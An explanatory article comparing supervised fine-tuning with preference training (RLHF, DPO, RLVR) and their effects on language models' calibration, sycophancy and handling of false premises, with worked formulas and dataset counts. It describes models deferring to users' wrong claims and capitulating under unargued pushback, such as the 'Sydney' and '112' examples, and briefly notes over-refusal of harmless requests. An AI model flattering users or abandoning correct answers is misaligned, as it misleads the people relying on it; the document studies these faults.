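# Supervised fine-tuning on human-written text compared with preference-based reinforcement learning: effects on calibration, sycophancy and the challenging of false premises

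## The two kinds of training and the three behaviours compared

Large language models begin as text predictors. Developers train them further to turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and since 2022 they have mostly used two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that a person, or a model standing in for one, would rate above the alternatives. Most assistants go through both, in that order.

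Both methods can change three behaviours that affect how far a user should trust the model: whether its confidence matches how often it is right, whether it gives way to a user who is wrong, and whether it challenges a question that rests on a mistake or admits that it does not know. Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the problems. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace overconfidence to preference training, whereas Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had traced it to supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage. Researchers usually blame preference training for flattery and agreement too, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most of the habit is in place before that stage begins. Some of this disagreement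 is real, but some arises because "supervised fine-tuning" and "preference training" each cover quite different procedures and data.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the first stage of this training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since web pages that contain one exam question often contain several. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

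Base models and assistants are less distinct than they were, because many developers now add a "mid-training" stage on a smaller, selected body of text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in theirs. Measurements on such a "base" model may already reflect some imitation of assistants.

SFT keeps pretraining's task of predicting tokens but uses different text. Each training example is a prompt followed by a demonstration, an answer for the model to imitate, and training raises the probability of the demonstration's tokens. The examples include no bad answers for comparison. The procedure doesn't check whether the demonstration is true or whether the model had any access to the information in it.

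OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of the full sequence. Ouyang and colleagues started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers.

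Next the contractors ranked answers that models had written. Each ranking covered between four and nine answers to one prompt, so it yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better). About 33,000 prompts went into this step. A second network, the reward model, learned from the pairs to give every answer a score *r*, under the assumption that the difference between two scores predicts the labeller's choice:

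$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An answer that scores one point above another should win about 73% of the time.

The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty held it back. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise was

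$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π_SFT the probability that it gave after the first step. The further the model drifts from its SFT version, the more it pays, and β sets the price. Without some such brake, the model can find answers that the reward model overrates.

Two details of this project complicate its use as a clean comparison. Ouyang and colleagues picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, so human preferences influenced even the model trained on demonstrations alone. They also asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The preferences recorded therefore depend on what raters are told to reward. They also vary between raters; the training labellers agreed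 with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

### RLHF, DPO and RLVR

The second and third steps of InstructGPT together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers have since replaced them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. DPO starts from the same kind of preference pairs and defines the score of an answer through the model itself:

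$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This reuses the penalty term from RLHF. An answer scores highly if the model now gives it more probability than the starting model, π_ref, did. Training then widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, using the same function σ as a reward model does. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open training recipe also from the Allen Institute, presents DPO as an equivalent route to the RLHF objective, with the reward model implicit in the assistant. DPO counts as preference training because the model still learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. In practice, classic RLHF scores new answers as the model changes, while DPO usually trains on a stored set of pairs.

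Ettinger and colleagues separated the effect of this objective from the effect of the text. They started with a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at that point in its training) and a set of preference pairs. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered its average score on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Both runs used the same preferred answers, but only DPO also used the worse answers. The benchmarks measure capability and don't directly measure sycophancy or calibration, but the result is good evidence that training a model to imitate a text has a different effect from training it to prefer that text to another.

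Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the reinforcement learning loop that DPO lacks. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name, replaced the reward model with a check that the answer is correct. If the problem is 17 × 24, the answer 408 receives the reward and any other answer receives nothing, even if it is polite or what the user hoped to hear. RLVR is not preference training because no one chooses between answers, though its training process resembles that of RLHF.

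Real training runs can blur this boundary too. The final training stage of OLMo 3 checks mathematics against reference answers and runs code against tests, but it also includes general conversation, where another model, Qwen3 32B from Alibaba, grades each answer between 0 and 1. These conversation prompts make up about 20% of the total for the reasoning version (OLMo 3 Think) and 29% for the chat version (OLMo 3 Instruct). The grader is given a reference answer for some of them. For open-ended ones it rates quality without a reference, which is much closer to expressing a preference than to verifying an answer. A change in sycophancy across this stage could therefore come from either the verifiable tasks or the model-graded conversation.

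### Who writes the data now

In InstructGPT, people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so the comparison was close to what the names of the two kinds of training suggest. In the open recipes that researchers mostly study today, models do nearly all of the writing and ranking. The counts below come from the dataset lists that Lambert and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues published.

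| Recipe | Demonstrations | Clearly written by people | Written by people, at most | What decides which answer is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 | all | all | rankings by hired labellers |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,344 | 1.8% | 23% | mainly ratings by GPT-4o |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 2,268,468 | almost none | almost none | which of two models wrote it |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | 0.3% | 9% | which of two models wrote it, and ratings by a GPT model |

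The low figures include conversations by volunteers (the OpenAssistant dataset), answers by paid annotators (No Robots, in Tülu 3 only) and a handful of replies written by the developers. The upper limits also include all of FLAN, Aya and SciRIFF, on the generous assumption that people wrote every answer in them. FLAN in particular is a compilation of older language-processing benchmarks, whose answers are poor examples of one person explaining something to another.

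Models wrote the rest. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to the new mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. Another 100,000 examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-4. A dataset described as "real user data" may therefore be real only in its prompts. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the demonstrations for OLMo 3 Think. OLMo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT version of Think, and its developers replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1.

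SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, follows the same trend. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes the recipe as built from public datasets. According to Weights & Biases, the demonstrations totalled 1.8 billion tokens and included answers from Qwen3-32B to fill gaps in the reasoning material. After SFT, Hugging Face used anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO.

The preference labels have changed at least as much. For most of the Tülu 3 pairs, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from those with lower averages. Two of the four criteria concern truth, and a rater who simply picks a favourite might give truth much less weight.

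To train OLMo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues had a large model (Qwen3 32B) and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) answer the same prompt, and always marked the large model's answer as preferred, without any person or model comparing the two. They cite SmolLM3 among the precedents for pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. For OLMo 3 Instruct, they added pairs judged by a GPT model rather than a person. For that model's conversational prompts, they also dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because judges and large models both lean towards long answers.

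A finding about "SFT" may therefore not be a finding about human writing. GPT-4o had been through preference training, and a model that imitates its answers could pick up habits from that training. If the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 is sycophantic, the cause may be imitation itself, the text it imitated, or the preference training of the model that wrote that text. To separate these causes, an experiment has to vary who wrote the text and keep the training method fixed. Zhu and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned one base model on human-labelled OpenAssistant conversations and on GPT-written Alpaca examples, and found that the GPT-written set harmed calibration more.

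The same caution applies to preferences. Yang and colleagues describe preference training as learning from pairs that people have annotated, and they suggest that human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than developers' choices of data. But for two of the three model families they tested, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, a model's judgement or model size determined which response was preferred in nearly every pair. Their experiment is therefore informative about preference training as open developers now practise it, but it cannot show whether human raters contribute to sycophancy, because they had almost no part in it.

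### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Weather forecasters have long judged their forecasts this way.

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Zhu and colleagues, who use ten bins of equal width, write it as

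$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *N* is the number of answers and *B_m* is the *m*-th bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and 26 are right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

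In this example, the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but ECE includes only the size of each error, not its direction. The two errors partly cancel in the overall averages (confidence 0.78, accuracy 0.74), so someone who compared only those averages would find a gap of 0.04 and think the model twice as well calibrated as it is.

A model with a low ECE can still be a poor one. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a 25% chance to each of four options on every question. It has an ECE of zero and is right a quarter of the time. They also distinguish confidence ECE, the version in the example above, from classwise ECE. Confidence ECE uses only the probability of the option the model ranks first, while classwise ECE uses the probability of every option, so their values are not interchangeable.

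All of this takes for granted that one knows how confident the model is, and there are three places to look.

The first measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Xiao and colleagues have the model answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, then divide that letter's probability by the total for A, B, C and D. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the model's confidence in A is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.20, which was spread over other tokens. Some of it might have been on the opening of "I don't know", so a model cannot get credit for admitting ignorance in this kind of test.

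A second way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. This works for free-form answers and needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but the result depends on the temperature setting. A model produces text by drawing each token at random from its probabilities, and temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw. At temperature *T*, each probability is raised to the power 1/*T* and the results are rescaled to sum to one, so temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so ten samples will normally agree even when that token is only slightly more likely than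 the alternatives.

Ettinger and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 during reinforcement learning, 0.6 for their main benchmarks and 0 for tests with tools. If a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1.0, those probabilities become about 0.91 and 0.09 at 0.6. Agreement rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the temperatures match.

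The third reading is the confidence the model puts into words, such as "I'm about 80% sure" or "this is probably right". Chat users and people who rate written answers see only this reading, so raters can reward a confident tone in their preference labels without seeing the model's underlying probabilities. The three readings can differ within a single model, so a claim that some kind of training "damages calibration" is incomplete unless it specifies which one the researchers took.

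### Giving way, false premises and abstention

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that compromise accuracy or sound judgement. Two forms of it need separate names because they require different tests.

Deference is a shift in a model's answer towards a claim in the user's prompt. For example, a model answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia. When another user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?", the model replies, "Yes, it's Sydney." Without the neutral question, one cannot tell whether the model is deferring or does not know the answer.

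Capitulation comes later in a conversation, when the model drops an answer it has already given. For example, a user asks for 17 × 6 and the model says 102. The user writes, "I don't think that's right." The model apologises and offers 112, even though the user gave no argument for changing the answer.

Changing an answer is not always a fault, since it helps when the first answer was wrong, and a model that was only 55% sure should change its answer more readily than one that was 99% sure. The tests that Yang and colleagues chose partly reflect this. SycEval challenges the model's first answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and Yang and colleagues score only the cases in which a right answer turns into a wrong one. In another test, from work by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their opinions before asking the model to choose between two positions. This test measures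 deference less exactly than it may appear to, because it counts any agreement with the user, so a model that would have taken the same side anyway scores as sycophantic.

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question. If a user asks, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?", a model that accepts the premise explains what impressed the committee about relativity, while one that challenges it replies that the prize was for his work on the photoelectric effect. The user has expressed no opinion, applied no pressure, and may not have noticed the assumption. A model can accept a false premise because of a tendency to please users or because it lacks the relevant fact, and the two causes need different remedies. Ouyang and colleagues listed failure to detect false premises among InstructGPT's remaining faults. ELEPHANT, a third test in the study by Yang and colleagues,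 includes a measure of whether the model accepts or challenges the user's framing of a situation, mostly in requests for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. For example, a user asks what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, and the model replies that no record of it survives. Whether abstaining is right depends on the question and sometimes on the model. Nobody can answer the question about Caesar, but a small model might do well to abstain on an obscure date that a larger model can give correctly. A model that abstains on every question makes no false statements but is useless, so an abstention rate means little without a count of the answerable questions the model declined.

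Both behaviours appear in current training data, but only in a small share of it. The demonstrations of Tülu 3 include 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, such as incomplete questions and questions with no determinable answer. These prompts make up 1.2% of the set, compared with 0.5% in OLMo 3 Instruct. CoCoNot also contains contrasting prompts, which resemble the problem cases but deserve an ordinary answer, and Lambert and colleagues found that these helped to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. The preference data of Tülu 3 draws on UltraFeedback, whose sources include FalseQA, a dataset of questions with false premises.

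## Predicting the effect on confidence from what each method optimises

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training each optimise a specific quantity, so one can calculate the probabilities a perfectly trained model would give to its answers. Real training stops short of that optimum, but the calculation shows in which direction it pushes a model's confidence. This applies to the model's probabilities, whether read from the tokens or estimated by repeated sampling, but not to the confidence it expresses in words. A model trained on demonstrations learns to write "I'm certain" about as often as the demonstrators did in similar contexts, which may not match how often the model is right.

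### Imitation copies the frequencies in the data

SFT minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt *x* and a demonstration with tokens *y*₁ to *y_T*, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y*_{<t} stands for the tokens before position *t*. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration, so the loss is low when the model gives the demonstration a high probability.

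Suppose that many people answer the same question, and 70% of them write A and 30% write B. If the model gives A the probability *q* and B the rest, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*). With natural logarithms, it is 0.61 there, 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.76 at *q* = 0.9 and 1.39 at *q* = 0.99. A model that assigns A a probability near 1 has a slightly lower loss on the 70% of demonstrations where the answer is A, but a much higher loss on the others.

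The same holds for any number of possible answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) write the average loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data.

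Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Cross-entropy is proper, but a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct answer is not. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes answer A is 70% likely and B is 30% likely, and who reports a probability *q* for A, has an expected score of 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Reinforcement learning maximises an average reward, which is also linear in the probabilities the model gives to its possible responses.

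Calibration also requires the demonstrations to be correct, because the model learns to copy what people write, whether or not it is right. If the demonstrations are correct, and A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to the model, then a confidence of 70% in A is well calibrated. If the demonstrations contain errors, the model copies those too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception without asserting it half of the time.

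### The optimum of preference training

Averaged over the model's answers, the RLHF objective of reward minus a penalty for drift from a reference model (usually the SFT checkpoint) is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward, so the best policy gives all probability to the answer with the highest reward. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the optimal model always answers A even if only 51% of labellers prefer A to B. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already concluded that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a model's range of answers.

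With the penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. One can rewrite the objective as β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Nothing the model does affects *Z*(*x*), so the best it can do is to bring the divergence to zero by matching π\* exactly.

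*Z*(*x*) cancels when one compares two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting ratio as their main tool:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

The rewards come from preferences, through the link σ(*r_A* − *r_B*) that reward models assume, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Turned round, if a share *p* of raters prefers A, the gap between the two rewards is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the preference odds. Putting that gap into the ratio gives a rule that one can apply by hand:

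$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times (\text{preference odds})^{1/\beta}$$

DPO aims at the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π\* to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities, then substitute that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. *Z*(*x*) cancels again, so the predicted rater choices depend only on the trained model and the reference model. DPO adjusts the trained model to fit these predictions to the preference labels.

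The DPO loss is a cross-entropy, and so a proper scoring rule, but it scores the predicted preference. Xie and colleagues stress that DPO fits the probability that one answer beats another, while SFT fits the probability of the answer itself. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, ideal DPO training yields a model whose implicit reward correctly predicts that 60%, but the model's probability of answering A may be far from 60%.

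### How a weak preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, so the starting odds are 2.33 to 1. Raters prefer A 60% of the time, which makes the preference odds 1.5 and the reward gap ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, so the exponent 1/β is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 57.7. The final odds are 2.33 × 57.7, or about 135 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 70% to 99.3%.

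If the raters instead prefer B 60% of the time, the odds of A fall by the same factor, to 2.33 / 57.7, or about 0.04. The probability of B rises from 30% to 96%, so the model now favours B, with a much higher probability than the 70% it originally gave A.

| β | Where developers used it | Probability of A if 60% prefer A | Probability of B if 60% prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for comparison | 77.8% | 39.1% |
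| 0.5 | DPO on summaries | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| 0.1 | DPO, default setting | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| 0.02 | InstructGPT | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A 60:40 split is a mild preference compared with real data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would correspond to a split of about 84:16 if they had divided in the same proportion on every pair of responses.

At β = 0.1, preference training turns a single 60:40 split in favour of A into a 57.7-fold increase in the odds of A. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, justifying that increase would take ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring A by 1.5 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They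 conclude that collapse onto one answer is often the correct solution of the objective. Better optimisation and more computing power would therefore not prevent it.

Near-certainty is a fault only if the favoured answer is often wrong. Suppose the 60% majority backs the correct answer on 80% of questions and the wrong answer on the rest. At β = 0.1, the model from the example favours the majority's answer on every question with 96% to 99% confidence, and that answer is right 80% of the time. Training may well have made the model more accurate, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points.

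Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, in which the trained model almost never gives the answers that a minority of raters prefer. They attribute it mainly to the reference model. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, even a strong preference for that answer may not be enough to make the trained model likely to give it. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model very often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain this, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

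*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. The two accounts describe different factors in the same formula, and which factor matters more depends on the task. In the worked example, the reference model contributes a factor of 2.33 and the reward a factor of 57.7, so the reward is likely to dominate for short factual answers. The reference model can easily matter more when comparing two long texts of unequal length.

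The formula describes answers that the reward model has scored, but researchers mostly measure calibration on multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that the collapse generalises, so a model trained to strongly favour one of two texts also comes to strongly favour one of four answer letters. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how neural networks generalise and doesn't follow from the formula.

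### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

The argument for cross-entropy so far assumes a model with the best possible loss, which no real model reaches. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, show that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely group.

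Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. A simple repair is to scale down the probability of every answer in the top group whenever the confidence is 70%, so that the group's total becomes 60%, and to scale up all the other answers to compensate. This lowers the average loss by about 0.023 per question, so the original model's loss was easy to reduce.

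Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this connection is exact. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, and only if, no adjustment of this kind would lower its cross-entropy loss on them. The adjustments can depend only on the model's confidence in its top group. A second version of the theorem covers nearly calibrated models. A perfectly calibrated model can still lack knowledge that would lower its loss, but rescaling its confidence alone would not lower it.

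The theorem holds for any model, however its developers trained it. To predict which models will be calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues add two claims that they have proved only in weaker forms:

- A base model has no easily learnable improvements left, because pretraining would already have found them. Earlier work proved something similar for idealised training, in which a slightly larger network minimises its loss.
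- The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can tell, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It needs to foresee only its own answer and need not know the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could then make the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

They derive three predictions, which their experiments broadly support. One is that base models that answer directly should be calibrated, even though nobody trained them for it. Another is that reinforcement learning and DPO can break calibration, because neither minimises cross-entropy on answers. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but it "does not preclude it". It also doesn't predict whether models will be overconfident or underconfident, whereas the formula for π\* points towards overconfidence.

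Step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt calibration, including in a base model. When a model works through a hard calculation, it usually can't foresee its final answer, so it can't adjust its confidence to that answer. If a comparison of two training methods uses one model that reasons before it answers and another that answers at once, a difference in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the training.

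### Testing the argument for supervised fine-tuning

SFT also minimises cross-entropy, so Nakkiran and colleagues include it among the methods that should give calibrated models. Their prediction covers only questions like those in the training data, and the model has to be calibrated on each type of question separately, because an error on medical questions could cancel out an error on history questions in the overall loss. They would not be surprised to see poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Xie and colleagues' argument similarly requires the training data to be representative of the task.

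Chat demonstrations often fail that condition. A developer might fine-tune a model on requests for emails, summaries and advice, then measure its calibration on multiple-choice medical questions. A low loss on the emails is little evidence that the model's confidence in answer C is accurate. If calibration suffers in such a test, the result shows that the cross-entropy argument guarantees little in practice, but it doesn't refute the argument, which doesn't cover this case.

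Most prompts in an SFT dataset come with a single reference answer, whereas the 70:30 example assumed many answers to one question. If a question appears only once, with the answer A, then A has a frequency of 100% for that question, and the model minimises its loss on it by being completely certain of A. This does little harm on the first pass through a large and varied dataset, because the model hasn't yet been trained on that answer and can do no better than estimate A's probability from similar questions.

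Repeated passes over the training data remove that protection. Once the model has memorised the answers, it can reduce its training loss by becoming certain of all of them, including those it could not otherwise have predicted. If this certainty carries over to new questions, the model will be overconfident. For example, if its top answer is still right 70% of the time on new two-option questions but its confidence has risen from 0.7 to 0.99, its loss on those questions has more than doubled, from 0.61 to 1.39, which a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss.

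Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT past this point, running 16 passes over the demonstrations although the held-out loss began to rise after the first. They kept going because the extra passes improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. This was sensible for their purpose, but it gave up the condition on which calibration depends. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that many image classifiers are overconfident because developers often keep training them for accuracy while the held-out loss rises, whereas developers of language models usually stop.

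Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT started from a different model than the published SFT baseline. That model had made only two passes over the demonstrations, 14 fewer than the baseline, with some pretraining text mixed in. A difference in calibration between the baseline and the final InstructGPT would therefore reflect both the reinforcement learning and the change in supervised training.

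Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe a related limit, the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error. They call the region above this threshold "non-calibratable", and further fine-tuning for accuracy can push a model into it. But a model above the threshold has some calibration error simply because of how the threshold is defined. The threshold also depends on the current state of model design, so a developer can't calculate it in advance to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

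### Testing the argument for preference training

The prediction of overconfidence depends on β. At β = 1, the example model moves only from 70% to 78% when raters prefer A, and at higher values it hardly moves. If the SFT checkpoint was well calibrated, a strong enough penalty preserves that, but the model learns less from the raters. The penalty also determines which answer the model ends up favouring. By a formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, a 60% preference for B overturns the example model's initial lean towards A only when β is below about 0.48.

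Real training may also stop long before the optimum. In experiments by Xiao, Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B had an entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability) of 0.92 after standard RLHF with β = 0.1, compared with 1.05 at β = 1. For OPT-1.3B the values were almost the same, at 1.85 and 1.84. The formula suggests a much larger difference. Most tokens in a long answer leave little room for choice, which may hide part of the effect. Even so, these figures are a reason to treat 99.3% as the value towards which training moves a model, even when it stops early, and not as a forecast for a particular model.

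Errors in the reward can also work the other way. In the example, many raters judged the same pair, and the reward model learned the 60% preference exactly. In the open recipes, a pair typically has only one label, so its recorded preference rate is 100% and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. A reward model that overfits such labels will exaggerate the gaps, and so will DPO. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that β can correct for this. If the reward model overstates every gap tenfold, a β ten times as large cancels the exaggeration.

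Changing the form of the penalty can also change the optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues show that the reference model's bias remains when KL divergence is replaced with other measures from the same family. They propose rewarding entropy instead, which removes the reference model from the formula and makes an answer's probability proportional to exp(*r*), so that a 60:40 preference yields a 60:40 model. Used alone, this reward badly damaged the text, giving OPT-1.3B a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7 under standard RLHF (lower perplexity indicates more fluent text). They therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference model already assigned the text a high enough probability. Even a model that matches the raters' preferences perfectly can still be miscalibrated, because 60% of raters can prefer a wrong answer.

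A reward for calibrated confidence addresses the problem more directly. Suppose the model states a confidence *c* with its answer, and its reward is reduced by the squared difference between *c* and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so a model that is right 70% of the time earns the most reward on average by stating 70%. Reinforcement learning may still make the model almost certain to produce the statement with the highest average reward, but here that statement is "I'm 70% sure".

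## Calibration after training on demonstrations, and whether human authorship matters

The cross-entropy argument predicts that SFT keeps a model calibrated on questions like those in its training data, but it doesn't cover other questions. Anyone with a base model and its SFT checkpoint can test this directly, and will usually have to, because developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

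### How to compare two checkpoints

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions in the same prompt format. Their confidence should be measured the same way, at the same temperature if it comes from repeated sampling. The results should report accuracy alongside ECE, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a change in either can affect it. Suppose a base model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, and SFT raises its accuracy to 68% while its confidence stays at 70%. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02. SFT has improved its calibration by raising its accuracy, without making it more cautious.

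A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error, which ECE leaves out. It plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence, so points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Zhu and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers, so it helps to print the counts.

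Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A low ECE can also hide the fact that a model gives every answer the same confidence, like the four-option guesser described earlier. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reveals this. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. The other gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of them, and gives the rest 0.45 and is right on 45%. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.15, where lower is better. The Brier score also tends to improve when accuracy does, so it can't replace the other figures.

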